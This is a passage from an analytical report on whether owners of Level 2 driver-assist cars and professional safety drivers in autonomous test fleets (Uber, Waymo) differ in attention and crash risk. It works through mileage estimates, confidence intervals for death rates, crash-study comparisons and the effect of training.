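| Ford | Make the same improvements to monitoring in its new cars |
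| Ford | Keep automatic emergency braking on during BlueCruise use, and limit speeding to suit the system, traffic and road |
| US Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines on keeping drivers engaged, reducing complacency and misuse, combining safety systems and setting maximum speeds |

The requests to Ford cover only new cars. Existing cars would get the improvements only if Ford chose to update them, and some improvements may need a camera in a different position. Ford has promised only to consider the requests.

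The NTSB also repeated its request for new cars that can detect an impaired driver and prevent or limit driving. NHTSA has missed the deadline Congress set for a rule on such technology. The technology might have kept the Philadelphia driver off the highway, even if the car could not tell whether she was looking at her phone or the road.

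## How far consumer and test-fleet crashes can be compared

Nobody can yet say whether owners of Level 2 cars or safety drivers are more likely to crash because they stopped watching the road. The two groups do nearly the same job, but mostly on different roads, and companies report their crashes under different rules. A fair comparison would need four kinds of information, all of which are incomplete for both groups.

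| What a comparison needs | Owners' Level 2 cars | Test cars with safety drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miles driven under supervision | Occasional totals from carmakers | Occasional totals from developers, plus yearly reports to California |
| Similar roads and speeds | Mostly highways, with a breakdown only from small studies | Mostly city streets, with few published breakdowns |
| Equal crash reporting | Only serious crashes that the carmaker hears about | Nearly all crashes, including minor scrapes |
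| A measure of attention | Camera data from small studies and a few investigated crashes | Cabin video that companies rarely release, with Tempe the main exception |

*A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) points out that NHTSA's order requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so researchers cannot calculate crash rates from the federal crash database. They have to rely largely on company announcements.

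### Miles under supervision

Uber does not seem to have published how many autonomous miles it had driven by the time of the Tempe crash, but earlier totals allow an estimate. Transport Topics' *Uber’s Self-Driving Fleet Logs More Than 1 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that the company's 200 or so test cars passed a million miles about a year after it began offering rides in Pittsburgh in September 2016. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Uber’s AI Self-Driving Cars and Trucks Have Already Driven 2M+ Autonomous Miles* later reported that the most recent million took 100 days. If Uber kept up that pace from mid-September 2017, it had driven about 2.9 million miles by the crash on 18 March 2018.

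Streetsblog California (2018) dated the second million to September 2017, which would put the total close to 4 million. That date conflicts with the Pittsburgh figure, so 3 million is a better, though rough, estimate.

Waymo's cars had driven 4 million miles by November 2017, nearly all with a safety driver, since the company was only then starting to run cars with nobody in the driver's seat (Waymo, 2017). By July 2018 they had driven 8 million miles on public roads (Segarra, 2018). Other test fleets were much smaller. General Motors' Cruise drove only 9,776 miles in 2016 (Fortune, 2017).

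Owners covered far more distance than test fleets. Tesla drivers had used Autopilot for more than 130 million miles by May 2016, the month of the Williston crash, according to Fortune (2016), and for 222 million by March 2017. Tesla's later safety reports are less useful for measuring distance because, as Goodall (2023) notes in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, they give average miles per crash but neither the total miles nor the number of crashes.

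The amount of work a driver has to do per supervised mile can also vary widely. *Uber's Autonomous Cars Struggled Before Arizona Crash, Report Says* (Gonzalez) reports that Uber's cars struggled to reach a target of 13 miles without the driver intervening. A driver who has to correct the car that often has many more chances to miss something than one whose car can hold its lane on an empty motorway for an hour. The fairest rate would therefore be crashes per system error, but no company publishes a count of its system's errors.

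### One death in three million miles

Uber's test fleet had one death in about 3 million miles, or 33 per 100 million. The national rate in 2016 was 1.18, according to TribLive, so Uber's looks 28 times as high. But with only one death, we can't tell whether the fleet was fairly safe and unlucky or very dangerous and lucky.

A 95% interval shows how wide the range is. Let λ be the number of deaths to expect over Uber's mileage, given the true risk. The two ends of the interval are the values of λ that would make the actual result, one death, only just believable:

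1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.025

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 5.57

A fleet with an expected 0.025 deaths has a 2.5% chance of at least one death, which sets the low end of the range. A fleet with an expected 5.57 deaths has a 2.5% chance of one or none, which sets the high end. Dividing both expected numbers by 3 million miles gives a range of 0.8 to 186 deaths per 100 million miles.

The national rate falls just inside that range. Uber's cars could therefore have been as safe as ordinary traffic, although a fleet with the national rate would have only about a 3.5% chance of a death in 3 million miles. This result depends on the mileage estimate, because the national rate would fall outside the range if Uber had driven less than about 2.1 million miles.

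Uber is also in this calculation only because somebody died, which makes testing in general look more dangerous than it was. By the same date, Waymo had driven roughly 6 million miles with no known death. That mileage estimate assumes a steady pace between Waymo's two totals. The table adds those miles and applies the same method to Autopilot up to the Williston crash.

| Fleet | Approximate miles | Deaths counted | Deaths per 100 million miles | 95% interval |
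| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uber, to March 2018 | 3 million | 1 | 33 | 0.8 to 186 |
| Uber and Waymo, to March 2018 | 9 million | 1 | 11 | 0.3 to 62 |
| Autopilot, to May 2016 | 130 million | 1 | 0.8 | 0.02 to 4.3 |

The intervals for Uber's and Autopilot's death rates overlap. If the two rates were the same, there would be about a 4% chance that at least one of the two deaths fell within Uber's share of the miles, which is mild evidence that Uber's testing was deadlier per mile. Including Waymo's miles raises the chance to about one in eight. Both calculations compare city streets with highways, where there are few pedestrians.

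Stanford CIS (2018) wrote in the month of the crash that the death "may not tell us much statistically" but was not reassuring either. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is as low as the national one. Uber had driven about 1% of that distance.

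### Why Ford's billion miles do not give a death rate

Ford's mileage is large but may not solve the problem. Drivers have covered one billion miles in BlueCruise's hands-free mode since 2021, according to Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* (December 2026). The San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes killed three people, which gives 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles. Taken at face value, that rate would make BlueCruise almost four times as safe as the national average.

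But those three deaths are only from crashes that the NTSB investigated. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB, so Ford could have missed others. Two more fatal crashes would double the fatal-crash rate.

The deaths and the miles also cover different periods. Both crashes happened by early March 2024, but the mileage total runs to the autumn of 2026. Ford said that use of BlueCruise rose 88% in 2025, so much of the billion miles probably came after the crashes, some of it with newer software. Calculating a proper rate would require either the mileage up to March 2024 or every death up to the autumn of 2026.

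Even if the count of two fatal crashes were complete, the interval would run from 0.24 to 7.2 expected crashes, a thirtyfold range. The national average is also the wrong benchmark, because it includes city streets, country roads and old cars. The billion miles are enough to show that fatal crashes with BlueCruise on are not common, unless a great many have gone unnoticed, but not whether drivers are safer using BlueCruise than they would be driving the same highways by hand.

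### Studies of Level 2 and Level 4 crashes

Some researchers avoid the mileage problem by comparing what the crashes were like. *Exploratory analysis of injury severity under different levels of driving automation* (Ding, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,001 Level 2 crashes from NHTSA's database and 548 Level 4 crashes reported to California between 2014 and March 2023. The researchers modelled how the road, weather, speed, type of driver and other factors affected the chance of no injury, a minor injury or something worse. Statistical tests showed that one model could not describe both groups, so they modelled each separately.

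| Share of crashes | Level 2 | Level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On a highway | 67% | 2% |
| At an intersection | 13% | 48% |
| On a local street | 19% | 46% |
| At 20 mph or less | 13% | 80% |
| At 60 mph or more | 16% | 2% |
| No injury | 89% | 66% |

The last row is surprising, because the Level 2 cars were travelling much faster and their makers had to report only serious crashes. Airbags deployed in 8% of the Level 2 crashes, a vehicle was towed in 8%, and somebody was hurt in 11%. Together with collisions involving pedestrians and motorcycles, these categories cover at most about 30% of the crashes, although the order required a report only if a crash met at least one such condition. The dataset may treat blank or unknown entries as "no". Whatever the reason, the injury figures are a poor basis for comparing the two groups.

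The study also cannot isolate the effect of a safety driver. Its "test driver" category includes staff who assist cars remotely, and it classes 18% of the Level 4 drivers as consumers, although no consumer could buy a Level 4 car. In the Level 4 model, test drivers are associated with a lower chance of moderate or worse injury, but the model covers only crashes that happened, so it does not show how often safety drivers failed to prevent one.

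*Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) used 2,380 records from NHTSA's database, covering 2021 to July 2024. An algorithm grouped similar crashes together, producing four groups, and the researchers then looked for features that tended to occur together within each group. Three groups mainly involved Level 2 cars, mostly Teslas, typically going straight ahead on fast roads. The fourth mainly involved Level 4 cars on streets with an average speed limit of 28 mph. In that group, 47% of the crashes happened at intersections, and in 40% the Level 4 car had already stopped.

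Both studies found the same split between highways and city streets, which makes it believable. They differ on where the Level 2 cars were hit. Palit and colleagues describe mainly frontal damage, while Ding and colleagues list the rear as the point of contact in 52% of Level 2 crashes. The difference matters because a frontal crash is much better evidence of inattention than being hit from behind. Frontal collisions were the largest group of crashes that NHTSA kept in its closer review of Autopilot, which fits Palit and colleagues' finding better.

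Palit and colleagues suggest that the Level 4 cars that had stopped may have had trouble recognising their surroundings. That may be true of some, but others may have been waiting at red lights. Neither study had data on whether the person in the driver's seat was watching the road.

### City streets, low speeds and rear-end strikes

Most of these differences would exist even if owners and safety drivers were equally attentive. Level 2 cars crash on highways largely because people use the systems there. In a study cited by Goodall, which covered mostly Teslas, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph. Uber, by contrast, limited its Tempe tests to 45 mph and kept its cars off highways, according to the NTSB.

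Low speeds give an inattentive driver more room to recover. During a three-second look away, a car travels 88 feet at 20 mph but 308 feet at 70 mph. If the driver then looks up and takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car needs another 63 feet to stop at the lower speed and 388 feet at the higher one. A test fleet in slow traffic could therefore have fewer severe crashes than owners on highways even if its drivers looked away just as often. However, city streets have more people and vehicles crossing the car's path, and these can appear at short range. It is hard to tell whether this added risk outweighs the benefit of lower speeds.

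City driving also involves more stops, which create more chances for the car to be hit from behind. Goodall cites his own earlier finding that automated test cars were rear-ended at five times the rate of human-driven cars, and that urban driving could account for much of the gap. These crashes add to a test fleet's crash count but provide very little information about its safety drivers.

Researchers can sometimes adjust for the type of road. From July 2018 to March 2021, Tesla reported crash rates that averaged 43% lower with Autopilot than without it. In a large study of American drivers, they crashed about twice as often per mile off freeways as on them. Goodall used that study to estimate both Tesla rates for the same mix of roads. In the first quarter of 2021, for example, the adjustment raised the Autopilot rate from 23.9 to 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles but hardly changed the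 rate without it. Over the whole period, the adjusted rate was only 10% lower with Autopilot.

The same adjustment would not help much in comparing Autopilot with Uber's Tempe fleet, because it needs both groups to have driven a reasonable distance on each type of road. Uber's cars drove no highway miles there, and Autopilot drivers covered few miles on slower roads. Comparing owners with test drivers of automated trucks on the same highways would be more promising, if the companies released their mileage.

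### Making the crash reports match

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, shows how much work it takes to make two sets of crash reports comparable. The study compared Level 4 vehicles with human drivers, so its results are not evidence about Level 2 systems. Its data on human drivers came from police records, which leave out many minor crashes that Level 4 companies must report to NHTSA. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of the Level 4 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the crashes met that standard, even counting the "maybes".

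After this filtering, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers in the same areas and years, and ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. Because the cars had no safety drivers, the study does not measure how well safety drivers supervise.

The match was still imperfect, because people fail to report many crashes that they should. Goodall cites an estimate that people don't report 15% of injury crashes and 24% of crashes with only property damage to the police. The human rate in such comparisons is therefore probably too low, which would make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is. Teoh and colleagues also warn that having people read every crash description will become unsustainable as the number of crashes grows.

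A simpler filter would keep only crashes that involved an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. But Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that towing means something different for a company's fleet. Among 2,450 ADS crashes, only the ADS vehicle was towed in 791 and the other vehicle was towed in 159, even though the ADS vehicle was usually the stationary one. Fleet operators tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight, whereas an owner might drive home with the same damage. The filter keeps 43% of the ADS crashes if any tow counts, but only 13% if tows are ignored.

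The written descriptions are not neutral either. Jang used a language model to classify, from the descriptions, which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the ADS vehicle had hit the other vehicle, but the model's classification matched in only seven. Jang attributes this to the way companies word their reports. Anyone judging a safety driver's attention from the same descriptions would have a similar problem.

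Even a single company's crash rate can vary several-fold depending on what counts as a crash. Uber's 37 known crashes and incidents before the Tempe crash equal about one every 80,000 miles. But days before that crash, Uber manager Robbie Miller wrote in an email that the company's cars were "hitting things every 15,000 miles", Smart Cities Dive reports. He may have included minor damage, or crashes that happened while a person was driving. Tesla's published Autopilot rate is based on a much narrower definition of a crash, so it can't be meaningfully compared with either Uber figure.

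### Does training keep safety drivers attentive?

Without a fair comparison of crash rates, people have drawn opposite conclusions about professional supervision. One conclusion is that training does not prevent complacency. Calinescu and colleagues write that people find it extremely difficult to stay attentive while overseeing automation, and that crashes among both ordinary Level 2 drivers and professional safety drivers show this.

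This explains why trained people sometimes lapse in the same ways as owners, by picking up a phone or falling asleep. The Tempe crash is enough to prove that training can't guarantee attention, but it doesn't show that training makes no difference, just as the deaths of people wearing seat belts don't show that seat belts don't work. To show that training has no effect, a researcher would need to compare trained and untrained people supervising similar cars, and the crash records contain no such comparison.

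The Tempe crash is also a poor test of whether good training works. Uber described its operators as "extensively trained", but Miller called them poorly trained in an email he wrote before the crash, and so without hindsight. Uber's demanding procedures required safety drivers to hold their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, ready to take over. But Vasquez worked alone and largely unobserved, at a time when Cruise put two people in each car, according to Fortune (2019). Nobody can separate the effect of her training from the effects of those conditions.

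Complacency does not fit the Uber crash perfectly, because people are thought to become complacent when a system rarely fails, and Uber's cars needed frequent help. But the cars may have needed less help on some routes than the fleet's average suggests. On the night of the crash, the car had driven itself for 19 minutes without interruption, on a loop that Vasquez knew well. A driver may come to trust a car on a familiar road even if it performs badly elsewhere.

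The opposite conclusion is that professional supervision works well, because known failures are rare. Uber's record supports this. If its safety drivers intervened at least once every 13 miles over 3 million miles, they intervened more than 230,000 times. The test car hit something while driving itself in only two of the 37 crashes and incidents before Tempe. If only one in a thousand interventions prevented a crash, the drivers prevented about 230 crashes.

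Effective supervision would explain how software with so many faults covered millions of miles with few serious crashes. But nobody knows what share of the interventions were necessary. Drivers may have taken over mainly because the car was hesitant or uncomfortable, in which case the figure of 230 is far too high. Nobody counted the errors that drivers missed without consequence, either.

A low crash count is even weaker evidence of attentive safety drivers in today's more mature test fleets, because their software may err too seldom for most lapses to end in a crash. Whether crashes count as rare also depends on the comparison. One death in 3 million miles is far more than would be expected from ordinary American drivers over the same distance.

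Both conclusions can be true if they are stated more weakly. Safety drivers may catch the great majority of dangerous errors when the software makes many of them, and some may still stop watching when little is happening. The evidence for the first claim is somewhat better for early fleets than for later ones, and neither claim shows how much training accounts for the drivers' successes or lapses.

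A company could test whether longer training makes safety drivers more attentive by randomly assigning half of its new drivers to a longer course and giving both halves the same cars, routes and shifts. Reviewers who don't know which training each driver received could count long looks away from the road in the cabin video. Several weeks later, the company could stage faults on a closed track to see who responds in time. Adding ordinary Level 2 owners to the track test would give the first direct comparison between owners and professionals facing the same failures.
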